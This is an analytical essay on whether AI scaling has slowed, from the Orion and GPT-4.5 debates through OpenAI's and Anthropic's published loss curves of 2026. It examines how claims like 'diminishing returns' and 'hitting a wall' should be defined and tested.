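The title of the 2022 essay was wrong if read as a forecast about deep learning in general. METR's time horizon has since risen from minutes to hours. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel reports every five years, published its third report in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces its main findings, including the panel's view that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach.

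Marcus was one of many who expected too little. The AI100 panel found that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announces a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge. It assumes that insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling the Transformer would go, and says the talk will address why.

In the 2025 article, Marcus defends the narrower claim that "pure scaling", meaning adding only data and chips, has failed to produce artificial general intelligence. His evidence includes xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made mistakes in simple mathematics and spelling. In one of his own trials, it described an earthquake in Montana that never happened.

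These errors are little evidence for or against the scaling law. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, 15 times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss. The law therefore predicts that a model like Grok 3 will be better than its predecessor but still make many mistakes. The errors are evidence against the expectation that a 15-fold increase in compute would produce a reliable system. That expectation is part of what Marcus calls the scaling hypothesis, the idea that scale alone leads to general intelligence. This hypothesis can be false even if every scaling law holds.

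Later progress doesn't settle the narrower claim, because developers added RL and longer reasoning to their larger pretraining runs. Nobody knows what pretraining alone would have achieved by now with the same money. Marcus expected longer reasoning to help for a while, at least on some problems, and noted that developers kept demonstrating it on mathematics and code, where they can generate large amounts of verified data. Some of the clearest gains did come in mathematics and code, but they transformed both fields, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's description of the industry as making "mild improvements".

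Whether the critics or the enthusiasts won depends on what counts as scaling. RL on a neural network is deep learning, so deep learning didn't hit a wall. But RL also involves more than adding text and chips to pretraining, so pure scaling may still have been insufficient. Obsolete made this distinction in November 2024, writing that the month's evidence pointed to a plateau in returns to pretraining, not a wall for deep learning broadly.

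### The reports about Orion

That evidence came from a series of press reports, most of them about Orion, a large model that OpenAI had finished training that autumn. In May, Altman had told staff that it would probably be significantly better than the company's previous flagship. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises what anonymous employees told reporters. Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but its final improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had also disappointed people inside those companies. According to The Information, as quoted in Obsolete, one OpenAI employee thought that Orion was better at language tasks but might not outperform earlier models at coding.

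All of these statements compare a model with someone's expectations, its cost or the size of an earlier jump. None compares a measured loss with the loss a scaling law predicted for that amount of compute. The headline of *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* still says scaling laws "break down", but the article describes models that fell short of expectations and a shortage of good training text, either of which can happen while the laws hold.

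Even a normal training run makes most of its progress early, so Orion's fast start and slow finish aren't evidence of a breakdown either. Going from a quarter of the training to all of it multiplies compute by four, which removes about 19% of the excess loss at an exponent of 0.154. This is only a rough guide, because the power law describes differences between separate models, not between stages of one run.

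One commenter on an internet forum later complained that news articles kept mentioning scaling laws without separating three possible problems: loss falling more slowly than the laws predict, scores on other measures improving more slowly, and people feeling that the new model was less of a leap than GPT-4 had been. The commenter admitted reading the coverage haphazardly, but the complaint fits the accounts above. The distinction matters because loss and ability don't always improve together, as was the case with GPT-4o and o3.

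Altman answered publicly, "There is no wall." He could have meant that the loss was still following the power law, or that OpenAI had some way of making better models. The second could be true even if the first was false, since OpenAI had introduced o1 two months earlier. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Sutskever was talking about pretraining and Altman may have been talking about all methods, so their statements don't necessarily conflict.

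Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most careful answer, saying that he saw no evidence of levelling off but that "it could stop at any time". Marcus had made the same point in 2022, when he wrote that the scaling laws were observations with no guarantee of continuing to hold.

### Sumner, Gwern and the word "diminishing"

The economist Scott Sumner wrote about the Orion story in a post on Econlib. He had argued for some time that language models face severe diminishing returns to more data. In his example, someone who fully absorbs ten well-chosen economics textbooks knows a lot of economics, but he doubted that the same reader would know even twice as much after a hundred. Bloomberg had just reported that three leading AI companies were "seeing diminishing returns" on their new models, and Sumner took this as a sign that development was in a lull.

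Sumner's textbook example describes a scaling law. If ten times as many books give less than twice the knowledge, and the pattern continues, knowledge grows as a power of the number of books, with an exponent below 0.30. Through introspection, Sumner had arrived at the kind of curve that AI researchers had been using to plan their models since 2020.

In the comments, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had followed the scaling literature closely, wrote, "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had used the measured rate of decline to design their models and forecast the results. The rumours about Orion mattered only because they suggested a problem beyond the decline that the power laws already predicted.

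Gwern then listed what that something might be:

- The training run might have become unstable and failed.
- Training might have gone normally, but with the model predicting text less well than it should.
- The model might not have had enough compute, because data centres large enough for a real jump weren't ready.
- It might predict text as well as expected without doing better on tests of specific abilities.
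- It might do better on tests without seeming any more useful to its users.

Only the second possibility would mean the scaling law had broken, and even then a single model would be weak evidence. A failed run is an accident, a shortage of data centres is a slowdown in inputs, and the last two possibilities concern the link between loss and usefulness. Gwern thought the press accounts were too vague to tell which possibility was right, and that some possibilities would be bad news for further progress and others much less so.

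Sumner accepted the correction, replying that the scepticism "may have been correct, but perhaps for the wrong reason", but also recalled hearing people claim that more data alone would produce big gains. Gwern suspected a misunderstanding about the word "more". An outsider might imagine 10% or 50% more data, while people who work on scaling mean ten or a hundred times as much. The people Sumner had heard probably had in mind the Chinchilla result, after which small, cheap models improved greatly because developers trained them on far more text. Sumner was thinking about the value of each additional book, while the people who disagreed were thinking about the total gain from vastly more books, which can be large even when each book adds very little.

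The two also differed over whether the text was running out. When Sumner mentioned a "data wall", Gwern replied that people had been announcing one since 2020, and that the claim was plainly wrong when they first made it. Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many took for the whole internet, left out Twitter, and developers had barely begun to license archives or pay people to write. This evidence about the supply of text has no bearing on whether returns diminish as the supply grows.

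Sumner concluded only that superintelligence may arrive more slowly than some of its proponents expect. Another commenter pointed out that this is almost a tautology, since nearly every forecast is less extreme than somebody's. Testing the claim would require knowing which proponents Sumner meant and what dates they gave. If their forecasts already used the power laws, diminishing returns are no reason to push the dates back.

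In a short note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern proposes that the phrase should mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. This definition limits the phrase to results that would be surprising, but it conflicts with the ordinary economic meaning, which Sumner was using. If both meanings stay in use, two people can look at a model exactly on the predicted curve and disagree about whether its returns have diminished. Writing "worse than the law predicted" avoids this ambiguity.

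Gwern's test also needs a reliable law to extrapolate from, since a badly fitted one, like the original Chinchilla law, can make a normal result look like a shortfall. The test doesn't account for cost either, so a model can match its forecast exactly and still lose money.

### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, calling it "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm" (that is, pretraining). Many people were disappointed. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, Trevor Chow recounts that even the launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and that the new model did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model 50 times cheaper. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

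Chow blames much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 on what people compared it with. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.5 with few releases in between. But between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, many versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, all improved by methods other than more pretraining. Seeing what the extra pretraining achieved means comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 and asking how much better it should have been.

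Chow estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One way to estimate this is to multiply a reported 280 billion active parameters by 13 trillion tokens and the usual factor of 6. Another is to multiply a reported 25,000 chips by three months and the speed each would have reached at 33% efficiency. Both give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4.

To estimate the expected gain from that increase, Chow used Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so Chow assumed that their training methods hardly changed and that compute explains most of the differences in their scores. Chow then fitted a trend to benchmark scores against compute and extended it to GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat this forecast. Chow got very similar results with a second method, which started from GPT-4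 and used an assumed fourfold improvement in efficiency per year.

The size of the compute increase also explains part of the disappointment. On Chow's figures, GPT-4 used about 80 times the compute of GPT-3. A tenfold increase is only about half as large on a logarithmic scale. With the Chinchilla exponent, it removes 30% of the excess loss, while an 80-fold increase removes 49%. The standard of comparison in the Orion leaks was the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by that standard a model exactly on the curve would have looked like a failure. Gwern had written in November that the gains from only a tenfold increase might well be subtle.

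A reader pointed out a serious weakness in Chow's evidence in the comments. Post-training improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and developers may have aimed it at the benchmarks in the plots. Some of GPT-4.5's score could come from post-training, in which case its pretraining may have been below the trend. Outsiders can't separate the two without access to the models before post-training. The forecast also extends a trend from one company's models to another's, at a scale beyond the largest Llama model. The plots are good evidence against a dramatic failure of pretraining, but they can't rule out a modest one. OpenAI later published GPT-4.5's loss, which gives a more direct test.

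The comparison with o3-mini shows whether pretraining was the best use of money in early 2025, and on many tests it wasn't. But GPT-4.5 could be a bad buy and still improve as much as the scaling curve predicted. Enthusiasts could cite it as proof that scaling still worked because they were talking about improvement per tenfold increase in compute. Critics were talking about improvement per dollar compared with the alternatives, so they could cite the same model as proof that scaling was finished.

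Those alternatives also explain why pretraining seemed to have stalled before GPT-4.5. For two years after GPT-4, every model that OpenAI released was smaller. Chow estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet are between a quarter and an eighth of GPT-4's size, with similar or better performance. The releases showed little benefit from larger pretraining runs because hardly any of the released models came from such runs. Chow expected developers to return to larger runs eventually, because RL in every domain that customers care about is expensive, and so are long chains of thought. A better base model helps in every domain and needs fewer tokens per answer.

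### The AI100 report of 2026

The vocabulary had changed little by November 2026. In the first finding that Smith reproduces, the AI100 panel wrote that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", and that this was moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin reported the finding under the headline "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road".

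The panel's sentence is about inputs. In Constantin's account, developers are running short of new, high-quality text, and compute for the largest models costs too much. Neither problem implies a break in the exponent or a loss close to its floor. The panel also didn't expect progress to stop. In its last finding, it called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and wrote that, if this pace continued, the next five would bring just as many surprises. But someone who read only the headline, with its image of a road running out, could reasonably expect progress to stop.

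OpenAI published its falling loss figures less than two weeks later, but they don't refute the panel's claim, because loss can keep falling while text and chips become harder to get. The relevant evidence, how fast developers are still increasing their inputs, is mixed. The slower growth in AI chip sales supports the panel's claim. But Epoch AI estimates that compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI was still growing at least threefold a year, so the constraint had not yet stopped rapid growth at either company.

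The panel's proposed way forward is also only a partial solution. Longer reasoning makes up for a shortage of text, but it runs on the same kinds of chips as training. If compute is the scarcer input, moving it from training to reasoning doesn't relieve the shortage.

### Common sentences and what would refute them

| Sentence | Possible meaning | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns are diminishing." | Each further unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. | A range of compute in which later units lower the loss by more than earlier ones |
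| "Returns are diminishing." | New models do worse than the known law predicts. | Well-tuned models that match forecasts made before their training |
| "Scaling has hit a wall." | The exponent has fallen. | Several larger models whose excess loss stays on the old line |
| "Scaling has hit a wall." | The loss has stopped falling. | Larger models whose loss is lower by clearly more than the noise between runs |
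| "Scaling has hit a wall." | The next large increase in compute won't pay for itself. | Revenue from a much larger model that exceeds the cost of training and running it |
| "There is no wall." | The loss still follows the law. | Several well-tuned models above the forecast, by a margin that grows with compute |
| "There is no wall." | Developers can keep improving models by some method. | Years of growing budgets without gains on tests that still have room for higher scores |
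| "The line is straight." | Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the excess loss. | A bend in the line that is larger than the measurement noise |
| "The line is straight." | Progress will continue at its recent yearly pace. | Slower growth in compute, with no faster growth in efficiency to make up for it |
| "We are running out of data." | Developers can't get much more fresh text of good quality. | Much larger collections of new text that lower the loss as much as the law predicts |
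| "Pretraining is dead." | Larger pretraining runs no longer produce better models. | A larger base model that beats a smaller one after the same later training |
| "Pretraining is dead." | RL and longer reasoning are a better use of money. | Better results from a larger pretraining run at the same total cost |
| "The new model is a disappointment." | It is below the trend for its compute. | Scores on the trend set by comparable models of other sizes |
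| "The new model is a disappointment." | It is poor value. | Better results than other models at the same price |

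## A test case: OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves, 2022 to 2026

Testing most of these sentences requires loss figures for large models, which the leading AI companies had long kept secret. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models (the models after pretraining and before RL) on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic published its own figures on December 4, both as part of a debate about safety. Pachocki wanted AI developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and several objections.

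### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI scored every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the other exact values. Mowshowitz compares GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with earlier models. The last column shows each model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

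| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
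| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years except in GPT-4.5. It then fell by about 0.15 in the eleven months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR puts it anywhere from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

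The range is wide partly because the slow rate averages over a very uneven period, with most of the fall before 2026 happening between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another reason is that OpenAI's gains in 2026 up to GPT-5.5 only brought the loss back to the level GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025. If we count only new record lows, the loss fell by 0.018 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and by 0.066 a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a little under four times as fast. The later rate probably understates the recent pace, because it spreads the 2026 gains over most of 2025 as well.

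### What an observer in late 2025 could have concluded

In December 2025, the newest model was GPT-5.2, which predicted OpenAI's code about as well as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Someone who saw these figures then might have concluded that the loss was near its floor, that the exponent had collapsed, or that OpenAI had stopped scaling up pretraining.

A floor would have looked plausible, since five of the six models in the table from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 had losses of about 0.90 or 0.91. The exception, GPT-4.5, had already reached 0.876, which ruled out a floor at 0.90 but not one at 0.87. We now know that the floor on this code is below 0.732, at least for current methods.

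It is unknown how far the floor is below the unreleased model's loss, and Pachocki acknowledges this, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The latest gains are much more impressive if the floor is high. The unreleased model has removed almost half of GPT-6.2 Astra's excess loss if the floor is 0.70, but only 6% if it is 0.30.

The flat stretch is also weaker evidence than its number of points suggests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, so they probably share a base model or have closely related ones. If so, their three points come from roughly one pretraining effort and aren't evidence that OpenAI repeatedly tried and failed to lower the loss.

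The best clue available in 2025 was that OpenAI's loss had risen, from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.902 for o3 two months later and about 0.91 for GPT-5.2. A floor or a smaller exponent slows the fall in loss as compute grows, but neither makes it rise. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had put less pretraining into the later models.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) had already provided outside evidence for that explanation. It argues that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling the later training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and it took far less additional compute.

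Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in later training. With the new techniques, $20 million in pretraining and the same $2 million would have been enough.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Larger models make RL experiments slower and more expensive, good training tasks take time to design, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up the later training of a smaller model as far as it could and released the result as GPT-5.

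Inputs to pretraining grew more slowly in this period, and not only at OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would give a 56-fold increase over the same period. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, tripling compute removes 16% of the excess loss, and a 56-fold increase removes 46%. An unchanged power law therefore roughly predicts a nearly flat curve.

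The loss should still have fallen somewhat, because better methods lower it even when compute stays the same. OpenAI seems to have used much of that gain to make its models smaller. Chow estimates that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4 but had a slightly lower loss.

GPT-4.5 is the only model from this period that tests whether a large increase in compute still worked. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, again on Chow's estimate, and its loss was 0.034 lower. The Chinchilla exponent implies that a tenfold increase cuts excess loss by 30%. For 0.034 to be 30% of GPT-4's excess loss, the floor would have to be about 0.80, but later models have reached losses well below that. Taken at face value, GPT-4.5 therefore improved less than the Chinchilla exponent implies, although that exponent comes from a different kind of text and may not apply to OpenAI's code.

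The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the new tokenizer the company introduced with GPT-4o. Its vocabulary is about twice as large, so it usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token carries more information, so the loss per token goes up even if the model predicts the text equally well.

If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, for example, GPT-4's loss would be 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-4.5's improvement would be 0.08 instead of 0.03. A floor of about 0.68 would reconcile that improvement with the Chinchilla exponent, and the data don't rule out such a floor.

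An observer in late 2025 would therefore have had good reason to believe that growth in inputs had slowed, but could not have ruled out a somewhat smaller exponent as well. Epoch AI also forecast that developers would return to larger training runs, because later training was growing so fast that tripling it would soon cost as much as tripling the whole budget. Under this forecast, GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The losses below 0.8 since GPT-6 are consistent with the forecast but don't confirm it, because better methods could also have produced them.

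### The plot that Raschka asked for

The plot of loss against training FLOP that Raschka asked for would help separate these explanations, because very different causes look the same when the horizontal axis is the date.

| Cause | Loss against date | Loss against compute |
|---|---|---|
| Input slowdown | Flat | Points bunch together at similar amounts of compute |
| Nearby floor or much smaller exponent | Flat | Points move far to the right but hardly fall |
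| Faster growth in compute | Steep | Points move quickly down the old curve |
| Better methods or data | Steep | Points drop below the old curve |

A rough calculation suggests how much the missing axis matters. If the drop in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is typical of a tenfold increase in compute, each such increase lowers the loss by 3.7%. Reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would then take about 50,000 times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, and any floor on the loss above zero would raise that figure. OpenAI can't have used anything close to this, so better methods and data would have to account for most of the fall.

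But with the invented 5% correction for the tokenizer, the same calculation gives less than 400 times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold yearly growth since GPT-4 would have provided about that much, so better methods would hardly be needed to explain the result. We can't tell how much of the 2026 fall came from compute without knowing the compute behind each model and how OpenAI handled the tokenizer.

Anthropic has released a little more information about its compute. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. That threshold is under half of Chow's estimate for GPT-4.5, which came out more than a year before most of these models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes the lower compute to rapid progress in algorithms and thinks a company could stay at the frontier without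 ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If so, Anthropic's recent models would drop below the old curve on Raschka's plot, with little movement to the right.

Even that plot would be open to dispute, because the compute of a training run is hard to define. A company may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's. Kaplan says that Anthropic needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If the horizontal axis includes only the final run, some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from compute that the company used elsewhere.

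### Explanations for the fall in 2026

According to 苏, Pachocki credits the faster fall mainly to long-running research and investment in compute, and says AI automation has contributed only a little so far. This doesn't explain why the results arrived all at once.

OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding better methods, and then applied all of them in a few new models. If so, the flat and steep stretches belong to a single, steadier trend, and the pace should drop back once OpenAI has used up its backlog of methods. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, roughly a quarter of METR's recent rate.

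The alternative is that research has become faster and the new pace will continue. The two explanations give very different forecasts. Pachocki expects unforeseen abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at METR's recent rate, and in about eighteen months at the long-run average.

Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, since a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't affect another company's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not their heights. The next table therefore converts Anthropic's losses into yearly percentages.

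| Period | Models compared | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 6% |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 9% |
| April to September 2026 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 12% |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview and an unreleased model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 17% |

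机器之心 describes the curve as plunging in 2026, which is too strong for the released models. Mythos Preview and Fable 5, two months apart, had the same loss. The last row probably exaggerates the pace because it compares a model at release with one that hasn't been released yet.

On METR's lines, OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before 2026 and by a little under 20% a year afterward. The two companies were therefore improving at fairly similar rates in 2026, and they differed more in earlier years. Techkoll reports that METR sees a less clear speed-up at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

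This supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up, but catching up doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic also seems to have sped up and had no comparable flat period to make up for. Most likely, pretraining research became more productive at both companies, and OpenAI's earlier neglect of pretraining made its change look several times larger. The comparison can't support a more precise conclusion because it uses percentages of total loss on two different texts, each with an unknown floor.

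### Whether the break is an artifact

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artifact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

The small test set is a limited problem because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy passage would affect all of them and partly cancel out in comparisons. A more serious problem is that newer models may have improved at code in particular. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would improve more at predicting its codebase than at predicting other text.

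Training details can also affect the loss. Kaplan lists several that could make it look worse without weakening the finished model, such as how developers reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. A change to one of these in early 2026 could have caused a single sudden drop in OpenAI's loss, but the loss kept falling from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model.

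Anthropic's figures are further evidence that OpenAI's speed-up isn't purely an artifact, since a quirk of OpenAI's test set or tokenizer wouldn't make Claude's loss fall faster. Such a quirk could still account for part of OpenAI's speed-up, which would be consistent with Anthropic's being milder.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

A plot of AECI scores made in 2025 would have shown no stall. The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, but the scores rose by 22 points in less than a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale RL.

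Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Comparisons between the companies are unreliable because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, but each of these examples compares models from the same company.

Techkoll reports that METR also found no change corresponding to the early 2026 break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own capability index. A smooth difference in scale can't hide such a sharp change. METR finds the mismatch puzzling because it expects a base model's loss to reflect at least some aspects of intelligence.

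On December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation. They think that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as for longer reasoning, and that OpenAI has improved this ability and its base models at different times. Suppose better use of output tokens added 15 points to a capability index in one year and the base model added none, and the next year better token use added 5 points and the base model added 10. The index would rise by 15 points in both years, even though the loss was flat in the first and fell sharply in the second.

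These numbers are invented, and METR published the idea as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the record of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning models. METR could check it by repeating the tests behind both indices, which let models use as many output tokens as are helpful, with a tight limit on tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the results should show slower progress before 2026 and a clearer break afterward.
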